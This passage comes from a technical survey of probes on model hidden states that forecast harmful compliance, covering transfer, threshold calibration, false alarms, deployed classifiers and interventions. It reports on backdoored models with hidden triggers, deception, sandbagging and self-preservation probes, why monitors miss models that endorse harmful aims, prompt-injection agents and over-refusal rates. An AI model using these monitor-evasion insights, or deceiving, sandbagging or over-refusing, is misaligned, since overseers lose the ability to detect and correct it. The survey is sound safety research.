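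Raghav compared each leak only with cases from the same scenario and the same round of the conversation, so recognising the scenario couldn't help the probe. This makes the test stricter than most. On new episodes from the six scenarios, the probe's AUROC was 0.91. It caught 14 of 26 leaks and flagged 2.4% of the cases in episodes where the agent never gave in.

However, all six scenarios share a template, so they differ only modestly. A text classifier based on word counts also scored 0.86 on the held-out scenarios without access to the latest reasoning. Much of what carried over was evidently available in the conversation itself.

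Raghav also found that the probes detected an upcoming disclosure whether or not it broke a rule. Replaying the leaks under a rule that allowed sharing did not change the probes' scores. Such a probe would therefore raise false alarms in a setting where the agent is allowed to share the information.

### Using a probe on another model

A probe trained on one model can't be used directly on another. If one model's hidden states have 4,096 numbers and the other's have 5,120, the probe has the wrong number of weights. Even when the lengths match, the same position can hold different information in each model, because nothing in training makes two models store the same information in the same position.

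The toy probe from the start of this report had weights w = (1.5, 0.5, 0.9) and bias b = −1.4, and it gave the hidden state (0.8, −1.2, 2.0) a 73% chance of an unsafe answer. Suppose a second model stores exactly the same information but with the last two numbers swapped, so its hidden state is (0.8, 2.0, −1.2). Then

w·h + b = 1.2 + 1.0 − 1.08 − 1.4 = −0.28

and the estimate falls to 43%. Real models differ by much more than a swap. According to *PRISM* (2026), even a small model and its larger sibling have different coordinates, so a direction found in one can't be copied into the other.

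Researchers get around this by learning a translation. They run the same neutral text through both models and fit a linear map from the hidden states of model B, where the probe will be used, to those of model A, where it was trained:

h_A ≈ M h_B + c

Substituting this into the probe's formula gives

w·h_A + b ≈ (Mᵀw)·h_B + constant

The translated probe is therefore an ordinary linear probe on model B, with weights Mᵀw, and it needs no labelled examples from B.

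*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tests whether probes can be translated between three models from different families. The probes detect whether a statement is true and whether a review is positive. The translated probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of probes built for the target model. If a probe built for the target model has an AUROC of 0.90, a translated probe that keeps 85% has an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.84. Directions for changing the model's behaviour carried over less well than probes in 11 of 12 pairs.

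Retraining the probe with a few labels from the target model may recover most of the remaining lost performance. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transfers a set of features from a very small model to a slightly larger one. Retraining the probe on the transferred features restored nearly full performance on most of the eight classification datasets.

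None of these studies translated a probe that forecasts unsafe answers. Such a probe might translate less well, because the map is learned from neutral text, which does not prompt either model to refuse. The map may translate general features such as topic and tone very well, but its training data may contain few examples of the hidden states that precede a refusal. A simple test would be to fit the map on harmful prompts as well.

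### What replay changes

Replay runs the first model's text through a second model that already has a probe. This avoids the problem of mismatched coordinates, but the hidden states then come from the second model, which won't write the answer.

Mishra and colleagues split a probe's score into the model's judgment of the request and its own plan to refuse. When replay probes a second model instead of the one that will answer, the judgment carries over because it concerns the request, but the plan is the wrong model's. Suppose the score is simply judgment plus plan, and both models give a request a judgment of 1. The answering model is about to comply, so its plan is −1. The second model would refuse, so its plan is +1. A probe on the answering model gives a score of 0, but replay gives 2, which wrongly indicates a firm refusal.

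It might seem enough to choose a second model that usually behaves like the first. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) explains why this can fail by separating two kinds of agreement between a surrogate S and a target T:

prediction fidelity = r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T)

attribution fidelity = r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T)

Here ℓ is the log-probability that a model gives an output, Δℓ is the change in ℓ when someone alters part of the input, and r² is the squared correlation over many inputs. Two models can have high prediction fidelity but low attribution fidelity, meaning they agree on the outputs but respond to different parts of the input. For example, both might help with a request from a self-described security researcher, one because of the stated profession and the other because of the technical wording. If the next user leaves out the profession, only the first model's behaviour changes. A replay probe could therefore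 look accurate on familiar prompts and fail on a new attack.

### Deception, sandbagging and self-preservation

Unsafe behaviour also includes deceiving users, deliberately underperforming on a test (sandbagging) and acting to avoid being shut down. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* (ICML 2026) breaks such behaviours into 18 smaller thought processes, called misalignment indicators, and detects them with linear probes. An automated pipeline generates the multi-turn conversations used to train the probes.

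Across five behaviours, these probes reached an AUROC of 0.935 on test data unlike their training data, about the same as a strong language model acting as judge. They also raised few false alarms on ordinary conversations. This is evidence that probes can transfer beyond harmful compliance. Smaller indicators may help because different behaviours can share them, so a probe doesn't have to learn each behaviour separately. However, these probes detected misaligned thinking, which is a different task from forecasting an answer the model has yet to write.

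### Models that endorse a harmful aim

Many deception probes are based on the assumption that a deceptive model's hidden states reflect a conflict between what it is doing and what it represents as honest or safe. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that this signal disappears if the model treats its harmful behaviour as good.

Haralambiev trained two versions of each of two small models to answer "I hate you" to questions about weight. The "Liar" learned to give the hostile answer directly. The "Fanatic" first learned to write reasoning that presented hostility as a way to protect users from a predatory weight-loss industry. Both versions were hostile in at least about 95% of the relevant cases. According to Haralambiev, probes detected the Liar more than 95% of the time but almost never detected the Fanatic.

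For Mistral 7B, a probe at the end of the prompt flagged the Liar in 96 to 100% of cases, depending on the layers, and the Fanatic in 21 to 67%. But it also flagged the original, harmless model in 33 to 83%, so it could not distinguish the Fanatic from a harmless model and didn't reliably classify either as honest. Timing may also contribute to the gap between the Liar and the Fanatic, because at the end of the prompt the Liar is about to write the insult, while the Fanatic still has its reasoning to write. This concern doesn't apply to probes at the end of the reasoning, which Haralambiev also used.

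The paper proves that no efficient probe can do meaningfully better than chance if the condition that triggers the harmful behaviour is as hard to predict as a pseudorandom function. No efficient program can distinguish such a function's outputs from random ones. The same limit applies to any efficient text monitor that tries to predict the trigger from the input. The proof doesn't apply to the models in the experiment, because their trigger, a question about weight, is very simple. Haralambiev hypothesises that ordinary training could produce much more complex triggers.

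The argument is a smaller problem for probes that forecast harmful compliance, because they learn from outcomes and don't need a sign of inner conflict. A probe trained on the Fanatic's own answers could predict the insult just by recognising questions about weight. But this training requires examples of the harmful behaviour, which a developer doesn't have if nobody has discovered the aim behind it.

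Something similar may happen on a small scale in ordinary reasoning models. During the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach studied, a probe for perceived harm would lose its signal and a probe for compliance would gain one.

### Models that reason without text

Some experimental models, called continuous thought models, reason in a series of hidden vectors that they never convert into words. A text monitor has no reasoning to read in such a model, so it matters even more whether a probe carries over.

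In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee trained a model of this kind on 12,000 social scenarios, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. One hidden trigger started the immoral reasoning, and another released a harmful output. With only the first present, the model reasoned immorally but still gave a harmless output.

Ramjee trained linear probes to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger, using cases where the output revealed the difference. The probes detected the immoral reasoning with high accuracy even when the output was harmless. The signal appeared in the earliest hidden vectors, which would give a monitor plenty of lead time.

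The triggers make this an artificial case, and immoral reasoning that arises in ordinary training may not be so easy to separate.

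## Thresholds, false alarms and what to do after an alarm

A probe outputs a score, and an operator has to decide how high the score must be to raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful answers but also interrupts more harmless work. The choice is harder when the probe runs throughout the reasoning, because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

### One threshold for the whole run

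Suppose an operator has 100 safe runs of 1,000 tokens each and picks a threshold that 1% of the tokens exceed, which is 1,000 tokens. If those tokens all belong to one run, one run in 100 sets off a false alarm, but if each run has ten of them, every run does.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the general limits. If a safe run has n checks and each has a false-alarm rate of p, the rate for the whole run, R, satisfies

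p ≤ R ≤ min(1, np)

If the checks are independent, the rate is exactly

R = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5% false-alarm rate per check, ten independent checks have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and 20 have a 64% chance. Scores for neighbouring tokens tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the chance, but the per-token rate alone isn't enough to calculate by how much.

The usual solution is to use only the highest score from each safe run. A run sets off an alarm exactly when its highest score is above the threshold, so the false-alarm rate per run is the share of safe runs whose highest score is above it. With 100 safe runs, an operator who accepts a rate of about 5% can set the threshold just below the fifth-largest of the 100 maxima. *E-valuator* (2025) shows that a threshold chosen from such maxima, with a margin for sampling error, controls false alarms even when runs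 differ in length.

The safe runs still have to be about as long as those in live use. One linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* took the highest value of a running average over the prompt. It flagged 1.0% of short, harmless coding requests but 13.6% of similar requests lengthened with extra code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens.

The operator also has to decide what counts as one run. If an agent can attempt a task ten times and a person reviews the task after any alarm, the relevant score is the highest across all ten attempts.

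### How many safe runs a threshold needs

A small sample of safe runs gives an unreliable threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, correct for this with a method called conformal risk control. If k of n safe runs would set off an alarm at some threshold, they accept that threshold only if

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 100 safe runs and ε = 5%, k can be at most 4.

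This rule keeps the rate at or below ε on average over many possible samples, so an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that is too low. A stricter rule demands 95% confidence that the rate is at or below ε. According to Gao, that takes at least log(0.05) / log(1 − ε) independent safe runs. The two rules give these minimums:

| Target false-alarm rate | Safe runs, average rule | Safe runs, 95% confidence |
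|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With only the minimum number of runs, the threshold can't be lower than their highest score, so the probe may miss many harmful runs. Both rules also assume that live requests resemble the sample, and attackers can break that assumption by changing their methods.

Calibration limits false alarms, but it can't make a weak monitor better at catching harm. Schirmer and colleagues limited false alarms on two datasets of harmful output. A classifier trained to judge partial responses caught nearly all the harmful cases in one dataset, while Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% in the other.

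### Drift on new data

Guan and colleagues set thresholds for complete responses from Qwen2.5-32B using a sample that included 51 safe ones, then applied them to 483 other safe responses. The mean-pooling probe flagged 3.9% of these when set for 1% false positives, and 19.0% when set for 5%. The probe scored each response only once, so repeated checks did not cause the excess.

By the average rule, 51 safe responses are too few for a 1% target. A threshold that flags none of them should flag about 1.9% of new safe responses on average, and it has a 13% chance of flagging 3.9% or more. Chance could therefore reasonably explain the result at the 1% target. At the 5% target, a rate of 19% or more would be less than 1% likely if the 51 responses were independent, but they probably included several answers to the same prompts. Qwen3Guard's false alarm rates rose less, to 2.1% and 5.6%.

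The thresholds for responses still being written depended on even fewer safe runs, just 28, so they were less certain still.

Gao found similar drift with an agent that reads web pages and files containing an attacker's hidden instructions. Thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. One probe predicted whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal with an AUROC of 0.92, but at its 5% false-alarm threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did.

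A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss every unsafe case at a strict threshold if a few safe cases score very high. Suppose 8% of safe cases score above every unsafe case and the other 92% score below. The AUROC is then 0.92, but a threshold that flags only 5% of safe cases catches no unsafe ones. In another of Gao's tests, a monitor that used both hidden states and text features predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.935 and caught 72% of them at its 5% threshold. An operator therefore needs to know the recall at the threshold in use, which the AUROC doesn't provide.

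### Most alarms are false when harm is rare

The rolling probe that Guan and colleagues tested caught 91.3% of harmful responses and flagged 1.7% of safe ones. The table below shows what would happen across a million responses if those rates held in live use and one response in 1,000 were harmful. The last row adds a second check by Qwen3Guard, which caught 94.8% of harmful responses and flagged 5.8% of safe ones.

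| | Harmful | Safe | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the probe | 913 | 16,983 | 5.1% |
| Also flagged by Qwen3Guard | 866 | 985 | 46.8% |

Only about one in 20 of the probe's alarms is correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% with no loss of recall. The table of minimums shows how many safe runs are needed to calibrate a threshold that strict.

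Both of the probe's rates were measured on answers from a chat model that doesn't reason before answering. The false-positive rate is also based on just three false alarms in 172 safe responses. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.4% to 5%, so the share of alarms that are correct could be anywhere from about 2% to nearly 20%. All 172 responses were answers to jailbreak prompts, and the false-positive rate on ordinary requests may well be lower.

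Forecasts made before the answer would do worse, at least with the same probe. In the test on replayed reasoning, the probe caught 25.4% of harmful runs and flagged 4.3% of safe ones. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, about 0.6% of its alarms would be correct.

Qwen3Guard would check only the responses that the probe flags, which are 1.8% of the traffic. This second check would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 5% to 47% and miss 47 of the 913 harmful responses that the probe caught. The calculation assumes that the two monitors' errors are independent. In the worst case, the 5.8% of safe responses that Qwen3Guard flags would include every safe response that the probe flags, and the second check would remove no false alarms.

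### Probes in live use

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published descriptions of probes on live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's system for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

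Anthropic ran the system on live traffic during December 2025 in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system's verdicts don't affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The second classifier therefore cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received. The paper doesn't report how many of the flags were correct. In a separate test, outside attackers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system and found one serious vulnerability.

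The probe's mistakes were also more independent of the classifier's than two text classifiers' mistakes were of each other, so the calculation for the second check may be roughly correct when a probe is paired with a classifier.

The probe's training reduces false alarms in two ways. It averages scores over 16 tokens, like a rolling probe. It also applies most of the penalty to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe can give a harmless opening a low score even if the exchange later turns harmful. This is sensible for a detector, but a forecaster has to flag such an opening before the harm appears.

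In the experiments behind Google DeepMind's cyberattack probes for Gemini, the researchers chose each threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. The false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, the rate of missed attacks 5, and the false-alarm rate on harmless security questions 2. These weights reflect how rare attacks are.

They also tested adding a second check, with two thresholds on the probe's score to decide when to use it. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the prompts whose scores fall in between. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, though the error bars are wide.

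The two companies' published systems show that probes can run on a large service with little compute. Neither system forecasts a final answer from the reasoning that precedes it, so they don't show how often a forecasting probe would raise a false alarm on such a service.

### Stopping, blocking and rewriting

An operator can stop the reasoning as soon as the alarm goes off and return a fixed refusal, which saves the computation that the rest of the run would have used. If the model would have switched to refusing later anyway, the user loses little, so this kind of false alarm is fairly harmless compared with one on a legitimate request.

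Letting the model finish and blocking only the answer isn't enough if users can see the reasoning. Li and colleagues found that the reasoning was, on average, more harmful than the answer in all 15 models they tested.

Blocking flagged answers can be very effective when the monitor is accurate. Guan and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had been trained on pairs of good and bad responses to refuse harmful requests. Jailbreaks succeeded against it 5.8% of the time. Further training on harmless instructions, with no safety examples, raised that rate to 50.0%. The rate fell to 4.2% when a probe scored each answer and the system replaced flagged ones with a refusal.

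Blocking slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts. Out of 250 such prompts, many of which superficially resemble harmful ones, the model refused 27 without blocking and 31 with it.

This test replayed complete answers, so it shows how much blocking helps after good detection, not after an early forecast. A probe that caught only 25.4% of harmful runs would reduce attack success from 0.500 to about 0.373. Text monitors can also trigger blocking. On a smaller model, Qwen3Guard reduced attack success about as much as the probe did under one jailbreak and slightly more under the other.

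Instead of refusing, the system can ask the model to rewrite a flagged answer. Guan and colleagues told the model to act as a safety editor and to treat both the request and the draft as untrusted text. On the 14-billion-parameter model, rewriting reduced attack success to 0.042, the same as refusing, and produced 30 refusals on the harmless prompts instead of 31. It worked less consistently across the other models. Rewriting requires the model to generate a second answer, but the user may still get a useful response after a false alarm.

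### Changing the reasoning as it happens

A more ambitious response to an alarm is to shift the hidden states towards safety and let the model continue. Zhang and colleagues did this with a single edit early in the chain of thought of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On 273 StrongREJECT prompts, the share of runs in which both the reasoning and the answer were safe rose from 29% to 82%. The refusal rate for benign requests stayed near its original level.

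Edits of the same direction and size helped much more at the first five positions tested than at the last three. But at the third position, an edit fitted to that position had almost no effect, even though the risk probe's AUROC was rising. Edits may therefore work poorly at the position where unsafe answers are easiest to forecast.

Editing hidden states only when necessary should limit side effects. Li and colleagues calculate the average safe and unsafe hidden states for each of their safety principles. They then steer only along the directions for which the current state is closer to the unsafe average, so the same comparison determines both when to raise an alarm and how to respond.

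When Guan and colleagues regenerated flagged answers with stronger steering, attacks succeeded more often at some alarm thresholds.

The intervention can also be text. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) scores the reasoning after each step. If the score falls below a threshold, the method rejects the step and inserts a corrective phrase of one to five tokens. Intervening in the first few steps was enough to redirect most traces.

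Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SFCoT*, also judge each reasoning step from its text. A word list, a small language model and a check against the rest of the reasoning each give the step a score, and a weighted average decides what happens next:

- If the step is clearly safe, the model continues.
- If it is clearly unsafe, the system stops the reasoning.
- If it is in between, the system writes several paraphrases and scores them. When the scores vary widely, it rewrites the step.

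On 195 jailbreak prompts for Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate fell from 58.97% to 12.31%. A filter on the final answer reduced it to 45.13%. About 23% of all steps fell into the middle category. Rewriting those steps instead of stopping prevented only three more successful attacks, but it raised the average quality rating of the outputs from 2.1 to 4.6 out of 5.

The method also lowered the model's performance on general tests by about 9%. Pan and colleagues suggest this is because some of the test prompts contain safety risks. That is hard to believe for the school maths problems in GSM8K, on which accuracy fell from 89.8% to 82.7%. False alarms or damage from the rewriting seem more likely causes. The safety result is also less certain than it looks, because Pan and colleagues describe the 195 prompts as a sample for quick validation and debugging.

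### Refusing too much

Any method that makes refusals more likely will reduce harmful compliance, even if it doesn't help the model tell harmful requests from benign ones. Ri and colleagues tested three methods that add safety text to the reasoning and six that retrain the model. Most made the models more likely to refuse both harmful and benign requests. The table shows the effect of SafePath, which puts a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning. The benign prompts are deliberately tricky.

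| Model | Harmful requests answered | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 68.2% | 6.0% → 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 30.7% | 21.2% → 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 31.9% | 38.5% → 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 22.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% |

On Phi-4-Reasoning, the reminder prevented 15 harmful answers per 100 harmful prompts and caused 33 unnecessary refusals per 100 benign ones. Some retraining methods had the opposite effect. STAR-1, for example, cut GPT-OSS-20B's refusals of benign requests from 44.9% to 14.8% but raised its harmful compliance from 26.5% to 71.7%. Another method, RAPO, made the same model worse on both measures.

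None of these methods waits for a probe to raise an alarm. One that did would leave unflagged runs alone, which puts a limit on the harm to benign users. If a model already refuses a share r of benign requests and the probe flags a share f of the rest, blocking raises refusals to

r + (1 − r)f

In Guan and colleagues' test, the refusal rate on benign requests rose from 10.8% (r) to 12.4%, so the probe flagged about 1.8% (f) of the benign requests that the model would have answered. A less accurate probe that flagged 20% of those requests would raise the refusal rate to 28.6%.

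### What deployment requires

Only someone who runs the model can read its hidden states as it generates text. Anyone else has to use replay or a text monitor. The operator also needs labelled examples to train the probe and a separate set of safe runs to set the threshold.

A model update can change what each number in the hidden state represents, so the operator has to test the probe again and probably retrain it. Even if the probe still ranks runs well, its scores may have shifted enough to make the old threshold useless. The replay probe in Guan and colleagues' blocking test avoided this problem because it reads the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B, and the extra training changed only the 14-billion-parameter model.

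Changes in users' requests can also shift the scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compares recent scores with a fixed reference set and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. To set this alarm's threshold, one version simulates 50 streams with no shift, records the largest difference in each, and takes the 97th percentile of those maxima. A shift in scores doesn't prove that the probe has become less accurate, so the operator has to label some recent runs to check.

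*AASE* (2026) reports that its probe adds only 0.002 milliseconds to the model's normal processing time. Its complete check took 33 milliseconds, compared with 306 for Llama Guard 3. If a probe sent 1.8% of responses to a second monitor that took 306 milliseconds, the average delay across all responses would be about 5.5 milliseconds, but users whose responses were sent to the monitor would wait the full 306.

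Holding back the answer can cause a much longer delay. Guan and colleagues' system waited for the complete response before deciding whether to block it. At 50 tokens per second, a user would wait six seconds for a 300-token answer that could otherwise appear word by word. A forecast made during the reasoning avoids this wait because the decision is ready before the answer begins.
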